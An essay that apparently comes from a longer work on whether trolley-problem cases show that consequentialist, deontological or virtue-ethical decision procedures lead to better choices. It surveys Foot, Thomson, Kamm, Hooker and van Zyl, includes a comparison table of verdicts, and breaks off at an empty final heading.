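# Trolley problems as a test of consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical decision-making

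## The cases, the three kinds of theory and the meaning of "better choices"

Trolley problems are short imaginary cases in which someone can save several people from death only by doing something that will kill one other person. Philosophers have discussed them since the late 1960s, and psychologists have run experiments with them since 2001. People often argue that the cases show which of the three main families of moral theory (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics) leads to better choices. That argument needs several premises that its users rarely state, and the philosophers who invented the cases had a different purpose.

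### The cases and the usual answers

In the Switch case, a trolley's brakes have failed, its driver has fainted, and it is running towards five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the Footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man leaning on the railing. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which will kill him. In the Transplant case, five patients will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and the man declines. The question is whether the surgeon may kill him and take them anyway.

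These details come from *The Trolley Problem* (1985) by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In each case, one person dies and five live who would otherwise have died. A sacrificial dilemma is any case in which harming one or a few people would prevent the same kind of harm to more. Choosing to do the harm is a sacrificial choice, whatever the reason behind it.

Most people's verdicts, meaning their judgments that an act is permissible, required or wrong, do not depend only on how many lives the act saves. They hold that the bystander may throw the switch, but that nobody may push the heavy man and that the surgeon may not operate. Thomson's evidence for this was informal. She wrote that everybody she had asked about Footbridge and Transplant rejected the killing, and that everybody accepted turning the trolley when its driver did it. For the bystander, she reported only her own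 feeling that he may act, and she allowed that some people would be less comfortable with it. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 68 percent said they would throw the switch and 8 percent said they would not, with the rest undecided or holding some other view. Thomson herself concluded in 2008 that a mere bystander may not turn the trolley after all, as the philosopher Frances Kamm recounts in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013).

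Some of the people Thomson asked thought that the driver morally must turn the trolley, while others thought only that he may. This difference matters for any comparison of theories. A theory that always requires the agent to bring about the best outcome fits the first view but not the second, although both groups would turn the trolley.

### Where the cases came from

The trolley problem comes from an article about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot was examining a principle that Catholic writers used in the abortion debate, that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though one may not aim at it. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from a track with five men on it to a track with one. In the second, a judge can stop rioters from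 killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot asked why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, when most of us would be appalled at the framing. She also asked why we may not kill someone to obtain "spare parts" for patients who need them, an early version of the Transplant case. Her answer was that the duty not to injure people takes priority over the duty to help them, but she claimed very little for it. She wanted to show that someone who rejects the Catholic principle need not conclude that "the size of the evil must always be our guide".

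Thomson named the trolley problem in a 1976 article, which also introduced the man on the footbridge. In the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer describes how she first replaced the driver with a passenger, and in 1985 with a bystander, so that the person deciding would have had no part in setting the trolley in motion. She wanted to know when killing is permissible and why. She adopted the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, so that a gain in total welfare is not enough to justify infringing someone's right, and remarked that "something like this must be correct".

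Both writers, then, largely assumed that morality involves more than producing the best outcome. Without that assumption there is little puzzle. Lillehammer points out that a strict act-consequentialist sees no basic moral difference between the driver and the judge, and so has none to explain. Kamm likewise presents the problem as a challenge for people who already believe in a constraint on harming the innocent, since they have to say what that constraint amounts to if it allows someone to turn a trolley onto a workman.

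The cases may still be useful for testing theories. Kamm compares them to scientific experiments, built so that one theory permits what another forbids, and opponents of consequentialism have long cited Transplant in support of their view. But the puzzle assumes that killing the young man is wrong, so it cannot also prove that it is. Anyone who uses it as a test has to defend the verdicts separately.

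Psychologists also used such dilemmas. As early as 1905, Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin a version in which the person on the side track was the switchman's own child. The modern research dates from 2001, when Joshua Greene and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of people answering trolley cases. In much of the work that followed, researchers sorted answers into "utilitarian" and "deontological" ones, which turned a question about when killing is permissible into a contest between theories.

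### The three families of theory

Consequentialism is the family of theories in which the rightness of acts depends only on how good the outcomes are. Its best-known member, utilitarianism, counts everyone's welfare equally. In the simplest kind, act-consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick into eleven claims, among them that only pleasure is good in itself, that actual rather than expected results count, and that the agent must do what is best, not just what is good enough. Most of these claims are logically independent, so a consequentialist can drop several and keep the rest.

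Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Promises are the textbook example. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of the disappointment and other harm that will follow, whereas for a deontologist the fact that the agent promised can count in its own right. Kamm describes deontologists' typical commitment as a side constraint, a limit that takes priority over producing the greater good rather than being weighed against it. Within that limit, deontologists can pursue good outcomes as energetically as any utilitarian.

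Virtue ethics explains right action in terms of good character, often as what a virtuous person would do. Its central concepts are traits such as courage, honesty, justice and kindness. Neither total welfare nor a list of forbidden acts is basic to it, so a verdict on Footbridge is harder to infer from the definition.

### What makes an act right and how to decide

A moral theory can supply a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right or wrong. It can also supply a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to decide. The two are easy to confuse, particularly in consequentialism. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest version of the theory as using one principle for both: the right act is the best one, and agents find it by calculating the expected value of each option.

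The criterion for a right act can differ from the best way of deciding what to do. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, imagines a timid employee who deserves a raise and knows he will lose his nerve if he stops to deliberate about asking for it. If asking would have the best outcome, the act-consequentialist criterion implies that he ought to ask, and also that he ought not to weigh the consequences first, because doing so would stop him from asking. He would do better to form the habit of speaking up.

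Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, had already used the distinction to answer a standard complaint, that act-utilitarianism collapses when anyone tries to apply it. A Polish text, Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should one expect of act-utilitarianism?"), sets out the complaint in detail. Someone who sits down to compare the merits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has, in effect, chosen not to rescue him. Calculating is also an act, so an agent choosing between A and B must also consider C, calculating about A and B, then D, calculating about A, B and C, and so on without end. Bales grants that this may be fatal to calculation as a method, but the right act could still be the one with the best results, even if trying to work out the results were a hopeless way of finding it. Critics were not the only ones to blur this distinction, since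 Bales quotes J. J. C. Smart, a leading defender of act-utilitarianism, offering it as a method for deciding what to do.

One of Railton's conclusions applies directly to trolley cases. Because quick, unreflective help is usually best in an emergency, a consequentialist has reason to acquire the disposition to give it. Sometimes that disposition will lead to an act with worse results than a moment's thought would have produced. Railton accepts that such an act is wrong by the consequentialist criterion, but holds that the agent was right to acquire the disposition. A consequentialist could say something similar about a surgeon whose training makes killing a patient unthinkable. Railton adds that a deontologist could adapt a number of his arguments.

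Some consequentialists want a closer link between how people should decide and what makes acts right. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, but finds it potentially problematic to do that and then deny rules any part in what makes acts right. Rule-consequentialists do give rules a part in this. They hold, roughly, that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. Railton suspects that this view is untenable, because following the ideal rules could be disastrous in a society where few other people accept them.

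### What "performs better" can mean

The claim that deontology performs better than consequentialism could mean three things. It could mean that deontology agrees more closely with considered moral judgment, which is what people think once they have the facts straight and have reflected without haste or a personal stake. It could mean that people who decide deontologically bring about better outcomes over many decisions. Or it could mean that deciding this way makes someone a better agent, or one whom others have more reason to trust.

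A surgeon might refuse ever to kill a patient for organs, without calculating how many lives it could save. Her policy agrees with nearly everyone's judgment about Transplant. Whether it also saves more lives over a career depends on facts that the case leaves out, such as how often surgeons misjudge a patient's chances and how many people would avoid hospitals where they might be killed for their organs during a check-up. Her patients may well trust her more than they would trust a colleague who was willing to consider killing a patient. But trust is not a reliable sign of good character, since people sometimes trust a charming fraud and avoid an honest doctor with a cold manner.

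None of these standards is neutral between the theories. Agreement with considered judgment favours a theory that philosophers have built and adjusted to fit such judgments. Counting outcomes favours consequentialism as a criterion of right action, although it may favour quite different procedures for making decisions. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not employ a Kantian morality, a form of deontology. Consequentialists in that world would have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory, because Kantian thinking would produce far better outcomes. For Railton, this would not refute the consequentialist account of what makes acts right.

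### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument from trolley cases to a ranking of theories runs as follows.

1. In at least some sacrificial dilemmas, the theories imply different answers about what to do.
2. One of those answers is correct.
3. We can tell which one it is.
4. The result carries over: a theory that gives the correct answer in these dilemmas will also lead people to better choices in other decisions.

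The conclusion is that the theory with the correct answer leads to better choices generally. Each step can fail.

The theories may agree in cases where they seem to conflict. Many deontologists accept turning the trolley in the Switch case, so accepting it does not distinguish them from consequentialists. A consequentialist also does not have to approve of the surgeon in Transplant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of consequentialism that treats violations of rights as worse than any other kind of loss. The five patients are dying of organ failure and nobody is violating their rights, so on that version the surgeon should leave the young man alone.

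There may also be no single correct answer. If throwing the switch is permissible but not required, two people can choose differently without either making a mistake. Some consequentialists hold that certain values cannot be compared, which allows for dilemmas that have no resolution.

Even if there is a correct answer, people may be unable to identify it. Arguments for an answer usually rely on intuitions, which are verdicts that seem true without being inferred from a theory. After decades of work on these cases, Thomson rejected the verdict on the bystander that she had once used against Foot's solution.

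The distinction between criterion and procedure raises the most difficulty for generalizing from the dilemmas to the rest of life. A correct verdict on Footbridge might support a claim about what makes acts right and still leave open how a tired, biased or badly informed person should decide. The cases also stipulate what will happen, a certainty people usually lack in ordinary decisions. Foot recognized this in 1967 when she noted that a real man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram went by.

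## What consequentialist and deontological procedures say in each case

Whether consequentialists and deontologists disagree about a trolley case depends on which versions of the theories they hold. Two further cases help to separate these versions. In the Driver case, Foot's original, the agent is driving the runaway trolley. In the Loop case, which Thomson introduced in 1985, the side track curves round and rejoins the main one. A diverted trolley would come back and kill the five if the body of the man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. In all the cases, the agent is assumed to know the facts, and the deaths are assumed to be the only consequences that matter.

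### Consequentialist procedures

Calculating consequences is the simplest procedure to apply. In every case, killing one person leaves four more people alive than not killing him, so an agent who decides this way must turn the trolley, push the heavy man and operate on the young man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives this answer for Transplant and Footbridge. These acts are required rather than merely permitted because, as Hooker explains, maximizing act-consequentialism makes an act optional only when some alternative would do exactly as much good, which is presumably rare.

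Some consequentialists avoid this result by holding that people have a duty not to make the world worse but no duty to make it better, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Bentham. The surgeon then has a duty not to kill the young man and no competing duty to save the five. It is unclear how a consequentialist could justify this limit. This view also seems to forbid the bystander from throwing the switch, which would make this kind of consequentialist stricter than many deontologists.

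According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists reject calculation as an everyday method because people are often ignorant or biased and need to be able to trust one another. The rules he thinks would do the most good include prohibitions on physically hurting others, stealing, breaking promises and lying. They also require people to take special care of their own children and friends, and to do good for others when this doesn't break the prohibitions. A rule to prevent disasters overrides all the others.

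The prohibition on hurting people rules out pushing the heavy man and operating on the young one. The driver will hurt somebody whichever track he takes, so the prohibition cannot settle his case, and the rule about doing good presumably requires him to steer towards the one. Switch is harder because throwing the switch hurts the workman, so on a strict reading the rules forbid it. But a rule-consequentialist can look for a better rule. A rule that allowed people to steer an existing danger towards fewer victims might well save lives without making anyone afraid of bystanders, whereas a rule that permitted Transplant would make people afraid of hospitals. The verdict on Loop would probably be the same as on Switch, since Hooker counts the effort of teaching complicated rules against them, and a moral code that distinguished between track layouts would be very complicated.

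The verdict also depends on what counts as a disaster. If five deaths are enough, the overriding rule allows the surgeon to operate. A rule-consequentialist who wants to protect the young man has to define a disaster as something worse than five deaths.

Two-level consequentialists, of whom R. M. Hare is the best known, use rules for most everyday choices but, unlike rule-consequentialists, judge acts by their consequences. Like Railton, they can call an act wrong and still approve of the disposition that led to it. A two-level consequentialist could train people never to push anyone off a bridge, approve of someone who refuses to push in Footbridge, and still hold that pushing would have been the right act.

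### Double effect

The Catholic principle that Foot was examining in 1967 is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version by Joseph Mangan (1949), with four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
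4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Turning a trolley is morally neutral in itself. The driver intends to save the five, the workman's death does nothing to save them, and saving five lives is a serious reason to act. So the driver and the bystander may both turn the trolley. Foot illustrated the difference in intention by asking what each agent would do if the victim survived. If the workman clung to the tunnel wall, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge who wants to calm the rioters needs the innocent man dead, and if the man "proves hard to hang", the judge will have to kill him another way.

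Pushing the heavy man fails the third condition, because the collision with his body is what saves the five. Transplant fails for a similar reason. In Loop, the trolley also has to hit the man to save the five, so on the usual reading the doctrine forbids turning it.

The surgeon might object that he does not intend anyone's death, since he needs only the organs and would be glad if the young man survived without them. Foot mocked this kind of excuse with a story about cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They consider blasting him out with dynamite, on the grounds that they want "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this, but would find it hard to say how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of it. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the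 agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose. The surgeon does this even if the death itself is useless to him. Quinn's version is also less strict, since it requires a larger benefit to justify such harm but does not always forbid it.

Foot's main objection to the doctrine of double effect was a case in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. His death is of no use to anyone. Like the workman's death in the trolley case, it is a side effect of saving five people, so the doctrine should permit making the gas. Yet making it seems wrong. In Kamm's trolley version, the driver can stop only by setting off a bomb, and a piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. She thinks he is not permitted to set it off.

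Some absolutists, among them the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, treat the doctrine purely as a prohibition and deny that it gives anyone permission to swerve the trolley. On this reading, the gas case is no objection to the doctrine, but the doctrine no longer explains why the driver may turn.

Intentions cause a further problem. Kamm imagines a driver who turns the trolley only because the man on the side track is his enemy. The same five people live and the same man dies, and she thinks the driver may turn it despite his vile motive. People may also decide what someone intended after deciding whether he did wrong. Experiments by Joshua Knobe in the 2000s found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to an agent who swerves a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Someone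 might think this agent intended the death, while the bystander who saves five merely foresaw it. If so, the moral judgment explains how the intention is described, whereas the doctrine requires the intention to explain the moral judgment.

### Negative and positive duties

Foot argued that negative duties are generally stricter than positive ones. A negative duty is a duty to refrain from something, such as killing or robbing. A positive duty is a duty to help, and she extended the term to cover acts of charity. The verdict in each case depends on which kinds of duty conflict. The trolley driver will injure people on either track, so he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. A doctor with enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient or five has only positive duties to weigh, and should save the five. The surgeon in Transplant would have to injure one person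 to help others, so he may not operate. For the same reason, a hospital may not make a gas that would save five patients but release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room, even though the sixth patient's death would not help save the five.

Thomson introduced the bystander because she thought Foot's ranking forbids too much. The bystander lets five people die if he leaves the switch alone and kills one if he throws it. Under that ranking, he must leave it alone, but in 1985 Thomson believed he may throw it.

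Thomson also asked about a surgeon who poisoned his own five patients to inherit from them, and who now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people, so a rule that one should kill one person rather than five seems to require him to kill the young man for his organs. She thought this plainly wrong. The rule is more plausible if it covers only choices between killing five here and now and killing one here and now. The driver faces such a choice, but the surgeon does not, because he has already given the poison.

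According to Kamm, even the restricted rule permits too much. Suppose the driver cannot steer, but can press a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. He has to choose here and now between killing five and killing one, so the rule requires him to press the button. Kamm thinks pressing it is as wrong as killing in Transplant, and that setting off the bomb is wrong too. In another of her cases, the driver can run down the five, turn the trolley onto a track where it will knock two people off a bridge, or topple one man to stop it. Toppling the one would cause the fewest deaths, but Kamm suggests that the driver may be permitted to kill the two and not the one, because the two would die as a result of his turning the trolley away from the five, whereas he would be using the one to block it.

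### The ban on using people

Many people would say that pushing the heavy man is wrong because it treats him as a thing. Kant's principle forbids treating any human being "as a means only", and Thomson tried to make this precise enough to apply. On her test, the agent uses the one person to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had that person vanished just beforehand. Without the young man the surgeon has no organs, and without the heavy man there is nothing to stop the trolley. But if the workman in Switch vanishes, the bystander can still save the five by turning the trolley. The principle therefore allows turning the trolley in Driver and Switch, but forbids pushing the heavy man and operating on the young man.

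Loop is the difficult case because the bystander needs the man on the side track just as the surgeon needs the young man. Without the man there, the trolley would come round and kill the five. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about Loop than about Switch, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She concluded that if the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses the young man, then on any plausible account of using someone, the bystander in Loop acts wrongly too.

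Some deontologists accept that conclusion and say that the bystander may not turn the trolley in Loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view as resting on a right not to be used for others' benefit without one's consent. They also have to accept other unusual verdicts, such as forbidding people in a lifeboat to kill and eat one of their number even when all of them, including the victim, would otherwise die. The ban does not cover Foot's gas or Kamm's bomb, since neither involves using the victim. On this view, consequentialist norms govern the rest of the morality of killing, and they would seem to permit killing one patient with fumes to save five.

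In 1985 Thomson proposed an alternative, under which an agent may take something that already threatens five people and make it threaten one instead, as long as the means he uses do not infringe an important right of that person's. This allows turning the trolley in both Switch and Loop. It forbids making the gas, because the fumes are a new threat. Pushing the heavy man does make the trolley threaten him instead of the five, but it requires toppling him off a bridge, which infringes his rights even if he lands unharmed. Thomson found this exemption plausible, but admitted she was not sure why morality should contain it.

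### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson retracted her view that the bystander may turn the trolley. She imagined a bystander who can leave the trolley alone, turn it right and kill a workman, or turn it left, where he is standing, and be killed. She argued that someone who wants to do a good deed, and could make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force it on another person. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman. Morality does not require him to die for five strangers either, so he may leave the trolley alone.

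In the ordinary Switch case, the bystander cannot turn the trolley on himself. Thomson argued that if he would not have done so given the chance, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman die. Even if the bystander would gladly have given his own life, the workman may be unwilling to die, and has every right to be. The driver, by contrast, will unjustly kill five people if he does not turn the trolley. Thomson concluded that the driver must turn it, that the bystander may not, and that Foot's ranking had been right.

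Kamm agrees that nobody has to die for the five, but she denies that we may impose on others only what we would accept for ourselves. We may sometimes draft a person into the army even though we would not volunteer and neither we nor he would be obliged to. Similarly, if several people are drowning, you need not give up the life preserver keeping you afloat, even to save five of them. But if you have a spare, you may use it to save the five rather than one other person, who wants to live as much as you do. Thomson could answer that you only let this person die, whereas the bystander kills. But then the objection to turning the trolley rests on the difference between killing and letting die, and the bystander's unwillingness to sacrifice himself adds nothing to it.

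Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that Thomson confuses the agent's character with the act. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives could hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's instead, but he should do it if that were the only way to save the five. Shaver also points out that people who approve of turning the trolley have always known that the workman has not consented. This seems right, since Thomson's second argument relies on their giving decisive weight to a fact they have already considered.

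Thomson suggested that so many people make what she now regarded as a mistake because killing appals them less when it takes a less drastic assault, and the bystander merely turns a trolley. Kamm replies with a case in which the bystander can stop the runaway trolley only by sending a second trolley into it, and the second one will run someone over on the way. He is again merely turning a trolley, but she doubts that people would approve. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also rejects Thomson's change of mind, but concedes that every proposed solution remains controversial.

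### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

If both the driver and the bystander may turn the trolley, and neither may topple a man or set off a bomb, the explanation must lie in how they kill. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm concerns the causal relation between the good and the harm. In her view, the trolley's leaving the main track and the five's being out of danger are the same thing, not cause and effect. The workman is therefore harmed by something that already includes at least part of the good.

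Kamm illustrates this with a case where the five are sitting on a large turntable. A bystander can swing them away from the trolley, but their arrival in the safe place will cause a rockslide that kills someone. She thinks he may do it, because the death follows from their being safe. But he may not save them with a bomb that will directly kill someone, because the explosion is only a cause of their safety. Pushing the heavy man in Footbridge is also forbidden, because the collision with him is a mere means of saving the five.

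Turning the trolley in Loop removes the original danger to the five but creates a new one, that the trolley will come round again and hit them. The collision with the man on the side track prevents this. Kamm's principle permits turning the trolley, but not giving it an extra push simply to make it hit the man. The principle forbids turning the trolley if a tractor is also heading for the five and only the trolley's collision with the man will stop the tractor, because the five would still be in mortal danger until the collision.

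Kamm regards this theory as unfinished. If the departing trolley would stop the tractor by running over a switch, and the man's death would play no part, turning the trolley seems permissible to her, but her principle as stated still forbids it. She also thinks that such a principle needs a deeper justification. She suggests that turning the trolley substitutes one victim for others, whereas toppling a man subordinates him to the people he saves. Without some such idea, it would be hard to see why these causal details should matter.

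### Threshold deontology

An absolutist holds that no number of lives could justify pushing a man off a bridge. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes an alternative, a threshold constraint, which forbids certain kinds of act only up to a certain point. Under such a constraint, five lives may be too few to justify the push, but a million may be enough. Foot left room for something like this, since she did not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, and thought that what we would be prepared to do "when a great many people were involved" was a separate question.

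A threshold has to be attached to a constraint, such as the ban on using people, and sets how many lives must be at stake before the constraint can be broken. If the threshold is above five, the answers in the five-life cases stay the same, but pushing and operating become permissible when enough lives are at stake. This gives an awkward result at the borderline in Footbridge. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, pushing the heavy man is wrong with 999 people on the track and permissible with one more, although the last person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. A defender can say that the threshold is vague, but even a vague threshold must lie in some region, and it is hard to say why it should be near a thousand rather than near a hundred.

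If a rule-consequentialist who accepts Hooker's rule about preventing disasters counts 1,000 deaths as a disaster, and a deontologist lifts the prohibition on killing at the same number, they may agree about whether to push the heavy man however many people are on the track. They would still disagree about why the prohibition exists.

### The answers side by side

The table gives each procedure's answer when five lives are at stake. In Switch, Footbridge and Loop, the person deciding is a bystander.

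| Procedure | Driver | Switch | Footbridge | Transplant | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialist calculation | Must turn | Must turn | Must push | Must operate | Must turn |
| Rule-consequentialism, with Hooker's rules | Probably must turn | Probably may turn | May not push | May not operate | Probably may turn |
| Two-level consequentialism | Probably turn | Probably turn | Do not push, though pushing is the right act | Do not operate, though operating is the right act | Probably turn |
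| Double effect | May turn | May turn | May not push | May not operate | May not turn, on the usual reading |
| Foot's ranking of duties | Must turn | May not turn | May not push | May not operate | May not turn |
| Ban on using people | May turn | May turn | May not push | May not operate | May not turn |
| Ban on using people, with a high threshold | May turn | May turn | Not for five lives | Not for five lives | Not for five lives |
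| Thomson's 1985 proposal | May turn | May turn | May not push | May not operate | May turn |
| Kamm's principle | May turn | May turn | May not push | May not operate | May turn |

The usual answers are to turn the trolley in Switch but not to push the heavy man. They are consistent with all of these procedures except act-consequentialist calculation and Foot's ranking. Most of the deontological principles allow turning the trolley, and consequentialists who decide by rules would also refuse to push, so neither answer shows whether someone is a consequentialist or a deontologist. Pushing is stronger evidence of consequentialism, but a deontologist with an unusually low threshold might also push.

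To find out which principle someone follows, one would have to change the case and see whether her answer changes. If she accepts the ban on using people, she should change her mind about turning the trolley when the side track loops back. If she accepts Foot's ranking, her answer should depend on whether she is driving the trolley. If she relies on double effect, she should be willing to make the gas. It would also help to ask whether she thinks the bystander must turn the trolley or only that he may, since an act-consequentialist has to say he must.

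## What virtue ethics says about the cases

Consequentialists and deontologists take the bystander's options as given and judge which of them he may choose. A virtue ethicist also asks what a good person would notice in the bystander's position and how she would feel afterwards. The virtue ethicist's answers about Switch and Footbridge depend on a description of the virtuous person that critics find hard to check.

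### How a virtuous person decides

Rosalind Hursthouse gives the best-known virtue-ethical account of right action in her book *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* (Liezl van Zyl, 2007) explains and criticizes this account. For Hursthouse, an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the same circumstances. She admits that this gives no guidance until we know who counts as virtuous, so she adds that a virtuous person has and exercises the virtues, and that a virtue is a character trait that human beings need to live well.

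Much of the guidance in virtue ethics comes from what Hursthouse calls "v-rules", which use the names of virtues and vices, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel". People can therefore act on virtue ethics without finding a perfectly virtuous person to copy, and Hursthouse thinks that even an imperfect person can usually apply the rules. A virtuous person would not lie to gain an advantage she did not deserve, because that would be dishonest and unjust. She would keep a deathbed promise even if breaking it would benefit people who are still alive, because she is true to her word.

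According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), we have far more words for vices than for virtues, and we can learn a lot about how to act by avoiding what the vice words describe. The article's examples include "brutal" and "calculating", which many people would apply to someone who pushes a stranger off a bridge. But they also include "feeble" and "pusillanimous", which a critic might apply to someone who stands by while a trolley kills five people. Rules based on virtue and vice words, called v-rules, do not settle which description fits.

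Choosing between them takes practical wisdom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains by comparing a morally mature adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child often hurts people he is trying to help, because he does not know what is good for them or how to bring it about. A wise adult would not hide a painful truth from someone who needs to know it. She also sees that some features of a situation matter more than others, and that occasionally only one matters. She considers consequences, including the five deaths, but has no formula for turning the number of deaths into a decision.

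Other virtue ethicists define right action differently. Michael Slote makes the rightness of an act depend on the agent's actual motives, so on his view Kamm's driver, who turns the trolley only because his enemy is on the side track, acts wrongly. On Hursthouse's view, the driver presumably does the right thing for a terrible reason, since a virtuous driver would also have turned the trolley. Christine Swanton considers several standards for a right act, which might have to be the best one available, good enough, or merely not vicious overall. If turning the trolley in Switch is best but leaving it alone is not vicious, her strictest standard requires the bystander to turn it, while her loosest permits either choice.

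### Van Zyl's treatment of Switch and Footbridge

Virtue ethicists have mostly stayed out of the trolley debate. In *The Trolley Problem: A virtue-ethical perspective* (2022), van Zyl suggests they regarded it as "none of our business", because the cases test moral principles and virtue ethicists do not think acting well means applying principles. She works through the cases anyway, starting with more realistic versions in which nobody has told the bystander what his options are.

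In Switch, a bystander sees a trolley heading for five people and has very little time to realize that he could turn it toward one person instead. A virtuous person might instinctively turn the trolley to save the five or hold back to avoid harming the one. Van Zyl accepts either response, but she thinks that a benevolent person who reflects on it later will probably come to believe that turning the trolley was best.

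In Footbridge, a virtuous person would not think of using the man beside her to stop the trolley. If asked later why she hadn't pushed him, she would dismiss the idea as impossible, because it is against her nature to see and use other people as objects. On this analysis, thinking of the switch shows presence of mind and concern for the five, while thinking of the man's weight as useful shows that the bystander has begun to see him as a tool.

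But anyone who has read about Footbridge, including van Zyl, has had this thought. Having it cannot be vicious, so the fault must be a readiness to act on it. A consequentialist will ask why a benevolent person would refuse to consider the only way of saving five lives. If the answer is that a benevolent person does not use people as objects, van Zyl seems to have restated the ban on using people as a fact about character. A two-level consequentialist, who also wants people to find pushing unthinkable, could accept van Zyl's whole description.

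Van Zyl's view differs from Thomson's version of the ban in Loop, which she discusses in *Virtue ethics and the trolley problem* (2023). In Lillehammer's summary, she holds that someone who diverts the trolley need not view the workman as an object or a means, even if his death is causally necessary for saving the five. On Thomson's test, the bystander uses the man because the five could not have been saved without him, whereas for van Zyl it matters how the bystander thinks of him. This seems to imply that two people could throw the same switch in Loop and deserve different assessments, if one only wanted the trolley away from the five and the other was pleased that the man was there to stop it. One would expect this result from a theory about character, though it would be awkward for a principle about which acts are permissible.

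Van Zyl also argues that trolley cases are poor tests of character, because they rule out many of the ways virtuous people distinguish themselves. Hursthouse notes that a virtuous person would be slow to accept that she had to choose between two great evils, and would look for a third option. On the footbridge, she might shout to the workmen or look for something else to throw onto the track. But in the case as stipulated, nothing else will work, so her efforts don't change the answer.

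### A right decision that leaves regret

In *Fallacies and moral dilemmas* (1995), Hursthouse complains that utilitarians and deontologists argue about how to resolve particular dilemmas and tend to overlook that these can be resolved "with remainder". The remainder is what is left of the overridden moral requirement, which may be distress, regret or guilt, or a new duty to apologize or compensate someone. She says writers on hard cases miss it because they ask only which of two acts is right.

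Suppose two bystanders throw the switch. One goes home pleased to have saved four lives on balance. The other is badly shaken, finds out who the workman killed was and writes to his family. If we judge only whether each act was permissible, we judge the two bystanders alike, although most people would think better of the second.

Hursthouse goes further and separates making the right decision from acting rightly. She defines a tragic dilemma as one from which a virtuous person cannot emerge with her life unmarred. In such a dilemma, a virtuous person can make the right decision and still do something "too terrible to be called 'right' or 'good'". She is not to blame, because the choice was forced on her. Van Zyl applies this to Michael Walzer's example of a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel leader to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. If a virtuous person would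 give the order, the politician has decided rightly, but Hursthouse would not say that he has acted well.

Van Zyl disagrees. If the politician chose correctly, for good reasons and with the pain he ought to feel, then refusing to call his act right withholds praise because of something he could not control. She would say that he acted well and should feel terrible. She uses a distinction from Foot to address the apparent conflict with Aristotle's view that virtuous people take pleasure in acting virtuously. If a woman finds it hard to return a dropped purse because she is tempted to steal, her honesty is flawed, but if it is hard because she is very poor, returning it is especially admirable. The politician's anguish also comes from his circumstances, since a callous man would find the order easier to give.

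Van Zyl treats what a person should feel afterwards as a further moral question. Someone may owe an explanation or an apology, or may need to overcome her grief to look after her family. Van Zyl cites Martha Nussbaum's reading of the Greek tragedy in which Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter to save his army. On this reading, Agamemnon is at fault for carrying out the decision with enthusiasm after agonizing over it.

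Her position seems the better one for Switch. If a good person would turn the trolley and grieve over the man it killed, little is gained by denying that this person acted rightly. But van Zyl concedes that her conclusion is counterintuitive, which should trouble anyone who relies on intuitions about the bystander. Regret also has a place in the other two theories. A deontologist can say that the bystander owes something to the workman's family, and a consequentialist can want people to find killing hard.

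### Whether the theory gives testable answers

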